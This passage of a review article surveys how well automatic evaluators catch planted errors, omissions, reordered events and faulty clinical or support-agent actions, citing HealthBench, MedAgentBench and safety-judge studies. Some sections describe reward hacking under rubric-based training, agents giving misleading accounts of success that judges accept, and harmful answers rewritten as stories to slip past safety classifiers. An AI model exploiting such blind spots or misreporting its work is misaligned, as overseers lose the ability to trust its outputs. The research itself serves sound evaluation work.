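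Averaging those verdicts again dilutes the effect of a single omission. There were about 38 facts to check per note, and the judge found an average of 95.3% of them in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing. With the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the test notes with omissions, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%.

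On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one, with room to reason, caught 36.9% with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about a tenth as much. Both methods missed most omissions and did worst when another mention of the fact survived elsewhere in the note. Of those 57 cases, the rule caught none and the single prompt caught 4. The surviving mention was usually under a different heading, where a reader might overlook it.

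The rule also depends on deciding which facts are critical, which is the same difficulty the VITAL labels have. Without written criteria, two leading models agreed on the seriousness of facts only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger set of facts. A physician who co-authored the study regraded ten facts that had triggered the rule and considered only one critical at first and six after reviewing the context, though all ten were clinically relevant.

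These results come mainly from one family of GPT models, usually with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised the plain judge from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the pipeline. Two judge designs, run on a Gemini model, scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on added or changed facts. The flag rates changed much more when Fox and colleagues tried the methods on 261 notes from commercial products. The rule flagged 52% of the notes with a known omission, but also 22% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault. Real notes leave out more facts in general, so a cutoff chosen on carefully completed notes doesn't transfer to them.

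The weakness also appears with naturally incomplete texts, not just those from which Fox and colleagues removed facts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. On answers that clinicians had annotated for omissions, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

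### True statements in a misleading order

A text can also mislead by reordering events, even if it leaves nothing out. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike hits Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. A summary that puts the trip to the movies first makes it seem to be the reason Mike hit Amy. Each event did happen, so a metric that checks them separately gives the summary full marks.

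Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text from it, adding one event at a time as if it came next. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

$$D=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

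Here $n$ is the number of events. At the easiest of four levels, $D$ is between 0.80 and 0.90, and at the hardest it is between 0.05 and 0.15. Human annotators checked 200 of the shuffled texts. They found that at every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original summary, at least 98% kept the events intact, and at least 94% read smoothly.

FActScore had an average area under the ROC curve of 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. Metrics that check whole sentences did slightly better, and the best of them, AlignScore, reached 56.6%. The best LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, read the texts as a whole and averaged 64.2%, with 68.8% at the easiest level and 58.6% at the hardest. The other judges were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well today's strongest models would do.

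Zheng and colleagues propose a score that includes the order of events. DoveScore separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as what Amy looks like, and checks both kinds against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts. Let $S_E$ and $S_D$ be the supported shares of event claims and descriptive claims, and $\alpha$ the share of all claims that concern events. With $D$ calculated from the supported events, the score is

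$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,(1-D)+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

Suppose the misleading summary also describes Amy as beautiful, as the source does. It then has three event claims and one descriptive claim, all supported by the source, so its FActScore would be 100%. But the summary puts the trip to the movies before two events that it should follow, so two of the three event pairs are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is therefore $0.75\times\tfrac13+0.25=0.5$.

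DoveScore reached 65.3% on the whole benchmark, almost 15 points better than FActScore with the same model but only one point better than simply asking GPT-4o mini to judge the text. At the hardest level it scored 57.9%, slightly below the judge. Dilution may again be part of the reason, this time over pairs of events. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order part of the score by only about 2 points, even if the swap reverses cause and effect.

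### Precision and overall reliability

One defense of FActScore is that it does what its definition requires. Min and colleagues presented it as a measure of precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. If one or two of 22 claims become false, a drop of 6 points is about right, and shortening an answer doesn't necessarily change its precision. On this view, the mistake is to read a score of 82% as the reliability of the whole answer.

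Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, keep the precision score and report recall next to it. Iyyer was also a co-author of *FActScore*. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of facts and has an LLM rate how relevant and how central each fact is. If $w_k$ is the resulting weight of fact $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the answer covers that fact and 0 otherwise, then

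$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Even without the weights, the choice between precision and recall can reverse a ranking. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked last of six models on precision (28.6%) and first on recall (44.4%).

Recall is harder to define than precision, because a good answer doesn't include everything in the documents. For example, when Fox and colleagues extended their rule from critical facts to less important ones, it caught 59% of omissions but also flagged 36% of the complete notes. A low recall score can mean that an answer lacks something essential, or only that it is short.

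The defence is convincing for FActScore's small response to a wrong key fact and its lack of response to omissions. It doesn't apply to the judges in the clinical experiment that were told to check for completeness and still missed most omissions. MontageLie is a less clear case. FActScore correctly reports that every extracted claim has support, but the text also gives an order of events, which the source contradicts. A claim such as "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John" would fail the check, but the first step loses the order when it splits the text into separate claims.

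The definition also does little to address the problem when developers use the score to train a model. Training on precision alone would reward a model for leaving out a central answer it is unsure of and adding background it is likely to get right.

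## Do LLM judges and grading rubrics penalise planted errors?

LLM judges and grading rubrics often give an answer with a planted error the same score as the original, even though both can give a decisive error more weight than one claim among twenty. A judge grades the answer as a whole, and a rubric lists the points that matter most. FBI, a benchmark that Doddapaneni and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of LLM judges with planted errors. Of its 2,400 altered answers, 516 have harmless edits and 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories. The errors concern facts, reasoning, writing or the instructions in the question. For example, a factual answer might have "electricity" changed to "magnetism", and a calculation might give 2 + 3 as 6.

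The five judges included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Prometheus 2, and on average they missed more than half of the errors. All five are now far behind current models, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between ways of using a judge remains more relevant.

### One answer, two answers or a reference

Doddapaneni and colleagues used the judges in three ways. In the first, the judge scored one answer to a question at a time, and an error counted as missed if the altered answer scored the same as the original. In the second, the judge saw both answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders, because judges tend to favor answers in a particular position, and an error counted as missed if the judge did not choose the original. In the third, the judge graded the altered answer with the original as a reference, and an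 error counted as missed if the altered answer got a perfect score.

The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, in percent. The last column is the share of harmless edits that changed the score, broke the tie or made the answer lose its perfect score.

| Method | Factual errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Writing errors missed | Reaction to harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, score and explanation | 54 | 25 | 57 | 29 |
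| One answer, with a grading guide | 73 | 33 | 85 | 4 |
| Two answers, with detailed rules | 42 | 32 | 64 | 28 |
| Reference | 11 | 4 | 26 | 37 |

Adding a grading guide made GPT-4 Turbo miss more factual errors, but also made it much less likely to change its score after a harmless edit. Without the guide, the score changed for 46% of factual errors and 29% of harmless edits, a difference of 17 points. With the guide, it changed for 27% and 4%, a difference of 23 points. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits were not limited to factual questions, but it suggests that the guide did not reduce the judge's ability to tell errors from rewording.

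The reference helped most, with a difference of 52 points for factual errors. This is partly because the altered answer matched the reference almost word for word, so the judge only had to find the differences. References in ordinary benchmarks rarely resemble the answers so closely.

A judge can also seem good at detecting errors because it is strict. When given a reference, Llama 3 70B denied a perfect score to 99% of answers with factual errors, more than any other judge, but it also denied one to 87% of answers with harmless edits.

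### Errors that a judge describes but does not penalize

An unchanged score can mean that the judge missed the error, or that it detected the error but did not lower the grade for it. To separate these cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues collected the judges' explanations wherever the original and altered answers had the same score, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether each explanation reported a mistake. In some explanations, the judge described the error but still gave the same grade as for the correct answer. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, because most of the explanations did not mention an error.

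A coarse scale may be one cause. The prompts with a grading guide at first allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to mark down a good answer for one wrong date. Extending the scale to 5 helped a little, but a finer scale doesn't help with errors that the judge never mentioned.

### Newer judges on engineering solutions

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) asked more recent judges to label individual steps rather than use a scale. They planted one defect in each of 120 correct solutions to engineering problems. In 60 solutions, they changed a digit in an intermediate result. In the other 60, they misstated a rule or formula but left every number unchanged. For example, one of these solutions calculates the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flow divided by the length of channel wall it touches: 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered step states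 the rule as length divided by area but keeps the same correct calculation.

Each judge labelled the altered step and the untouched one separately, with a correct worked solution in the prompt. A defect counted as caught only if the judge labelled the altered step an error and accepted the untouched one.

| Judge | Changed digits caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
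| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an untouched step, so strictness does not explain their detections. They caught most of the wrong digits but at most 37% of the misstated rules. In the hydraulic example, GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 flagged the inverted rule and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not.

The low figures for rules may partly reflect the prompt, which offered the label "other" for nonsensical or irrelevant steps. If that label also counts as a detection, the best result rises to 33 of 60. A judge might also treat an inverted formula above a correct calculation as a typo. That is defensible if only the result matters, but a student who copied the formula would get the next problem wrong.

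Human experts did better in a related test. Before using their problems, Gull and colleagues mixed 20 faulty ones among the 150 that 15 engineering experts were reviewing. Three experts reviewed each faulty problem, and all 60 reviews ended in rejection. This result is only loosely comparable with the LLM judges' results, because the faults all affected a number, the experts knew some problems were faulty, and they solved an example by hand before seeing the given solution.

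### Rubric scores after one medical error

A rubric should make a judge's task easier, since it replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by doctors and worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive points. A planted error can change this score only if it changes the verdict on at least one criterion.

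Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks: HealthBench Professional, which contains tasks set by clinicians, and LiveMedBench, which draws on cases posted online. The 13 error types include wrong doses, missed contraindications (recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient), invented studies and under-triage (advising a patient to wait when the condition needs prompt care). The model that planted the errors did not see the rubrics, so it could not target errors that it knew the rubrics covered.

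The edits were small. For example, the checking program allowed a dosage error to replace at most six tokens and an invented study to add at most two sentences. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs, and every reviewer of a wrong dose, a wrong threshold or a case of under-triage thought the error could change diagnosis or treatment. An edit of another type recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers rejected it, and one cited the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

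The two reviewers disagreed more about edits that only made a claim sound better supported. One altered answer attributed a correct figure on hair transplants to an invented registry of 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect treatment, but a doctor thought it might persuade a patient to consent. The reviewers agreed on 36% of the pairs for the four types of edit that add or exaggerate without contradicting the original, compared with 84% for the other nine types.

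The table shows how the rubrics scored the altered answers. Each benchmark used its usual grading model, GPT-4.1 or, for HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scores higher | Tie | Altered answer scores higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

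Ties were the most common result on all three. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench, so an error there is less likely to affect any of them. Some of the wins and losses are noise. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers a second time, 13% of the pairs got a different result, although the overall rates hardly changed.

Newer graders did somewhat better. On a second set of planted errors in HealthBench answers, the paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Gemini gave the altered answer a lower score in only 40% of pairs. The improvement varied by type of error. For unsupported additional diagnoses, the paired AUROC rose from 0.51 with GPT-4.1 to 0.78 with Gemini, but for wrong thresholds it stayed at about 0.54.

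How well graders detected the errors also depended on which model wrote the original answers. The paired AUROC was 0.664 for errors in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, and 0.608 for errors in answers by o3, which scored much higher on HealthBench. The o3 answers were more than twice as long, and graders caught errors in long answers less often. Length explained less than half of the difference in AUROC, and Farrow and colleagues have not found what explains the rest.

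### Why a rubric misses false additions

The type of error made more difference than the choice of grader. The table shows eight of the 13 types on HealthBench. The second column gives the share of reviews, out of 18 per type, in which a clinician judged the error capable of changing diagnosis or treatment. The last column gives the share of altered answers for which a majority of three LLMs judged that no question-specific criterion concerned the altered content.

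| Error type | Could change care | Original scores higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 24% | 0.85 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 34% | 0.77 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 39% | 0.76 | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 34% | 56% | 0.62 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 0.59 | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 69% | 0.54 | 72% |
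| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 72% | 0.52 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 0.52 | 95% |

Wrong doses and thresholds are among the errors that worried clinicians most, but they barely lowered the rubric scores. Doctors who write a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer must send the patient to hospital, and they can include a criterion that an answer advising waiting would fail. To catch a wrong threshold, they would have to foresee that the answer will give one and write the correct value into the rubric.

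False additions are even harder for a rubric to catch. A rubric can list the few facts that a good answer must contain, but it can't list every false statement that someone could add. No doctor would think to write a criterion against citing a nonexistent hair transplant registry, for example. An addition also leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, so the answer still meets every criterion it met before, just as its recall score would stay the same.

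Manasi Sharma's *RubricRobustness* (2026) supports the same conclusion. According to Farrow and colleagues, Sharma found that HealthBench scores change a lot when a sentence is negated but far less when irrelevant material is added. A negated sentence can contradict a fact on the list, while irrelevant material usually doesn't relate to any of them. But irrelevant material can be true, so a small change in score is not always a fault.

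A general criterion, such as requiring the answer to be medically accurate, covers every possible error but gives the grader nothing to compare the answer with, so the result depends on the grader's own medical knowledge. Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions based on research abstracts. With a general rubric, the paired AUROC ranged from 0.58 for the small model Qwen3-14B to 0.79 for GPT-4.1. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B scored 0.40, meaning that it rated the false answer higher more often than the correct one. With detailed rubrics written for each question, the models' scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.83.

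The detailed rubrics worked because they included criteria that check specific facts. Without those criteria, GPT-4.1's result on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. But the model that wrote these rubrics had read most of the abstract behind the correct answer, and rubric writers seldom know so precisely which fact an error will change. A simple entailment classifier given the same text did nearly as well.

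On HealthBench, the advantage of question-specific criteria was smaller. Individually, criteria about the altered content had a paired AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for general criteria and 0.51 for question-specific criteria about something else. That last group made up 92% of the question-specific criteria, so adding more of them does little. Rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra decisions favored the altered version almost as often as the original. Among pairs without a tie, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest.

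Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit. Their figure of 0.61 suggests a second limit, because it means even a relevant criterion favored the original answer only about 22 percentage points more often than the altered one. The definition of relevance may explain part of this. A criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, so one that only requires the answer to recommend the drug would count, even though an answer with the wrong dose would still meet it.

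### Naming the errors or checking every claim

One remedy is to add criteria for known types of error. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error definitions into a criterion worth −7 points and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The criterion for invented evidence flagged 91% of the answers with an invented study and 1% of their originals. The one for over-triage, sending patients to urgent care without need, flagged 86% of the answers with that error and none of their originals. Other criteria missed most of the errors they described, flagging 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of omissions. The criterion for failing to ask for missing information flagged 45% of all the original answers.

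The excellent result for invented evidence is misleading, because GPT-4.1 evidently flagged answers for citing a specific study, whether or not the study existed. Farrow and colleagues took 30 of the altered answers and replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of them as containing fabricated evidence, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". With real studies from before 2024, it flagged 8 of 10. The problem was hidden because GPT-4.1 flagged few of the original answers, probably because they seldom cited specific studies.

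The second remedy gives the grader evidence. In a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. Farrow and colleagues applied this to 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, excluding omission errors. The method extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It did best on some of the error types that rubrics handle worst, including wrong doses, invented evidence and additional diagnoses.

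However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be right, because nobody had checked the originals for errors. Others may be false alarms, which are more likely in answers with many claims. Answers in the dosage group had about 36 claims each, so a false alarm rate of 2% per claim would flag about half of them. A list of doubtful claims could still help a clinician decide what to look up, but a flag on the whole answer is only weak evidence that it contains an error.

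### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If two answers differ only by a wrong dose and the rubric scores them equally, training does not favor the correct one. Training can even encourage false content. If a model adds a paragraph that satisfies one more criterion but also contains a false threshold that no criterion mentions, the reward goes up, and training makes similar paragraphs more likely.

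There is some evidence that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factual. Farrow and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, as a demonstration of this. OpenRubrics and RubricHub, which each present a method for generating rubrics, report that training on those rubrics raised HealthBench scores. Those gains don't rule out a loss of factuality, because HealthBench scores miss many of the errors in question.

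Farrow and colleagues did not train a model with either remedy, and the false alarms from both suggest that they would need work before anyone used them as rewards. The penalty for invented evidence also falls on nearly every recent study, so it would probably teach a model to stop citing new research. A penalty for each claim that a search fails to support would favour answers with fewer specific claims.

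## Do safety evaluations register planted failures?

Safety evaluations register most planted failures when the evaluator can see the actions and the data behind them, but hardly any when it can see only the result. The clearest evidence comes from AI agents, which can take wrong actions as well as make false statements. For example, an agent might order potassium for a patient without checking the patient's potassium level, then truthfully report that it placed the order.

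### Planted errors in a clinical agent's work

Ghafouri used MedAgentBench to test whether LLM judges catch such errors. In this benchmark, an agent uses a simulated hospital system with 100 patients' files to look up data, record measurements, and order drugs, tests and referrals. Agents built on two open models made 1,260 attempts at 315 tasks, and the benchmark's grader accepted slightly fewer than half of the attempts. Ghafouri selected 137 runs that passed both this grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and added 56 scripted runs, mainly for medication tasks.

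Ghafouri made 416 copies of these 193 correct records, each with one planted error of one of eight kinds, and 60 copies with harmless edits. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged every record separately. Ghafouri varied how much of the record the models saw and which checks the prompt specified, which produced 32,112 verdicts. The harmless edits made little difference to the results.

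### Errors outside the judge's view

When an error left the agent's final answer unchanged, judges that saw only the task and the final answer had a paired discrimination (Δ) close to zero, although they flagged 56% of the correct records.

No judge could have done better. If an error changes nothing that the judge sees, the judge receives the same input for the altered record and the original. Writing $V$ for the part of a record that the judge sees,

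$$V(\text{altered})=V(\text{original})\;\Rightarrow\;P(\text{flag}\mid\text{altered})=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{original})$$

The expected Δ is therefore zero. A stricter judge flags both records more often, but neither strictness nor skill changes the expected Δ. The argument covers only judges whose verdict depends solely on the text they receive, so it doesn't apply to a judge that can also open the patient's file.

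Judges can miss an error even when it appears in the text they see. Some of the planted errors changed the final answer, for instance by misreporting a laboratory value, but Δ for the answer-only judges was 0.01 on those errors. Without the patient's file, a wrong value looks as plausible as the right one.

A detection rate alone can hide the problem. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* planted 300 errors in the records of a scripted customer-support agent that handles refunds. Four of the six kinds of error, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original, correct records exactly as often. It flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds and none of the 50 correct records about expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer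 orders, so the detection rate for each kind of error depended on which cases Mohammadi had planted it in. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the errors, and it still flagged the originals equally often (Δ = 0).

Sorting the errors by their consequences doesn't solve this. The same judge flagged 84% of the errors that led to a wrong refund or a missing action and 45% of the others, which suggests that it noticed the more serious failures. But the differences from the originals (Δ) are 0.39 and 0.05, and both come entirely from the two kinds of error that changed the reply.

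### What judges gain from seeing more

Ghafouri showed the judges more of each record in steps. The table gives the results when the prompt told them to check every step.

| What the judges saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
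| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges can spot a dose in the wrong unit from the actions alone, but they must see the returned data to know that the patient didn't need the drug. Adding the data raised Δ by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values, because the judges could then check the report against the data.

The agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. This may be because the reasoning can repeat the false value and make it look consistent. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of web-browsing agents, describes a similar failure in which judges accepted an agent's misleading account of its success.

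Some errors remained hard to catch even with the full record. Δ was 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for misreported values. Of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, nine included an explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's file. These judges, like some in the FBI benchmark, had found the error and still passed the record. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

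Detection also depends on what the prompt asks for. In *trajectory-judge*, a 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 errors that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct records. When the prompt asked only whether the reply was right, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69, although the model still saw every step.

The same model rarely checked the reply against the steps. In 50 records, Mohammadi had added an invented sentence to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the record. Δ was 0.18 for the judge that saw every step and 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply. The judge that saw every step caught one invented sentence, about a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 records. The test used only four invented sentences and one small model, so the result may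 not generalize. Stronger judges would probably catch more of the errors they can see, but their expected Δ would still be zero for the errors they can't.

### Graders, rules and judges miss different errors

Ghafouri also compared the judges with two methods that don't use a language model. One, the benchmark's grader, checks the agent's answers and orders against the correct ones. The other, a rule-based checker, looks for specific faults, such as an order without the required laboratory check. The table gives detection rates in percent, with the judges seeing the full record.

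| Planted error | Records | Grader | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
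| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader passed all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check because the answer and the order matched the originals. Here too, the error was outside what the evaluator checked. Agents also made this mistake in unaltered runs. The checker flagged nine of the 587 that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision.

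Flagging a record if either the checker or a majority of the judges objected caught 97% of the planted errors without an answer key. The 3% it missed must all be misreported values, since one of the two methods caught every error of the other seven kinds. The false alarm rate of this combination is less certain because Ghafouri chose the error-free records from those the checker had passed, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on them.

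Combining similar evaluators helped much less because they tended to miss the same errors. All six judges together reached a Δ of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. Mohammadi also ran one judge three times on every record and took the majority verdict, with no measurable gain. In 32 of the 42 records where the majority missed an invented sentence, none of the three runs had flagged it.

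### Few warnings are right when failures are rare

More than two-thirds of the records in these tests contained an error, whereas failures in ordinary use may be rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of faulty records, $t$ the share of them that the judge flags, and $f$ the false alarm rate. The share of warnings that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Gemma 3, which tied for the highest Δ in Ghafouri's test, flagged 85% of the faulty records. The published results are consistent with it also flagging 5 of the 193 correct records, or 2.6%. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 records were faulty, Gemma 3 would flag 85 of the 100 faulty records and about 256 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 25% of its flags would be right. If 5% of the records were faulty, 63% of its flags would be right. Qwen3 32B had the same Δ of 0.81 but flagged 5% of correct records, so only about 15%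 of its flags would be right if 1% of the records were faulty.

These estimates are rough because they depend on so few false alarms. The 95% interval for 5 false alarms in 193 runs is about 0.9% to 5.9%, so at a failure rate of 1%, Gemma 3's precision could be anywhere from about 13% to 50%. The uncertainty remains even when a judge raises no false alarms in the test. The step-checking judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged none of 100 correct records, but its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of records were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

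Low failure rates are realistic for harmful text too. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 538 questions and statements in Chinese, all about risky topics. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% across the models.

Rarity also has this effect outside language models. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one event detector on three pools of candidates and compared every detected event with an official index. False entries made up 81.7% of the dataset from the first pool, 9.0% of the dataset from the second and none of the dataset from the third. They point out that nobody can see this from the dataset alone, because it contains only what the detector accepted.

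A weak filter can also look good when the content it targets is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes a keyword filter applied to a collection of online comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for a filter that removed nothing.

### Judges of harmful text

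Safety judges decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, for example because it gives usable instructions for a crime. Researchers usually test them on answers that people have labelled. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) gave four open judges 100 such answers, half of them harmful. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful answers, LLaMA Guard 3 missed 4%, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 12% and ShieldGemma missed 50%. The judges also flagged between 10% and 22% of the safe answers as harmful.

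Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. Yet when the answers were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%, but that is only five more answers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference. Judges can miss far more when someone deliberately tries to evade them.

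Results can also be much worse in a different setting. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful in tests of how well four models' safeguards withstand attack. Human labellers found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. The study doesn't show how much harm judges miss overall, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed. The flagged answers are probably also harder than average for the other judges.

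*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test with planted failures. It includes four harmful and eight harmless answers to each harmful request. The harmless ones include refusals, answers to a different request and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. GPT-4o, with four different judging prompts, nearly always scored the harmful answers above the refusals, but it also treated the empty promises as harmful. Even when one prompt told it to classify them as safe, it gave them an average score of 0.96, where 1 means harmful. The best existing evaluator was a version of ROUGE that compared each answer with a harmful reference answer, probably because an empty promise shares few words with real instructions. A judge that Yang, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned for the task did better still.

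The two studies define harm differently. *HarmMetric Eval* counts an answer as harmful only if it would help the person who asked. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that labels useless instructions harmless is therefore correct under the first definition but wrong under the second.

For some kinds of harm, LLM judges agree about safety no more than chance would predict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose models judge answers by GPT-4o mini. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level. For safety verdicts on answers about violence, crime and similar topics, alpha was 0.60 in English. For advice in regulated fields such as finance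 and for automated decisions such as hiring, it was −0.04, although pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time.

Judges can reach such high raw agreement without distinguishing one answer from another. If five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe, ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, which gives 67% agreement. The real verdicts were similar, because Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no correct labels, so they could measure how much the judges disagreed but not how much harm each one missed.

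### What a test at known harmful rates would show

Labelled sets show how often a judge is wrong about individual answers, but developers usually report a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. An experimenter could test whether the measured rate follows the true one by mixing harmful and harmless answers in known proportions. The same design would work for measures of bias or refusal. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, similarly set the true share of positive items in simulated data and compare methods of estimating it.

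The straight-line response formula for the share of accepted claims also predicts the result of such a test. If the true harmful rate is $r$, the expected measured rate is $f+(t-f)r$. The table applies this formula to the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found.

| Judge and style of answer | True rate 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, original style | 12.0% | 12.9% | 16.3% | 29.2% |
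| ShieldGemma, original style | 10.0% | 10.4% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
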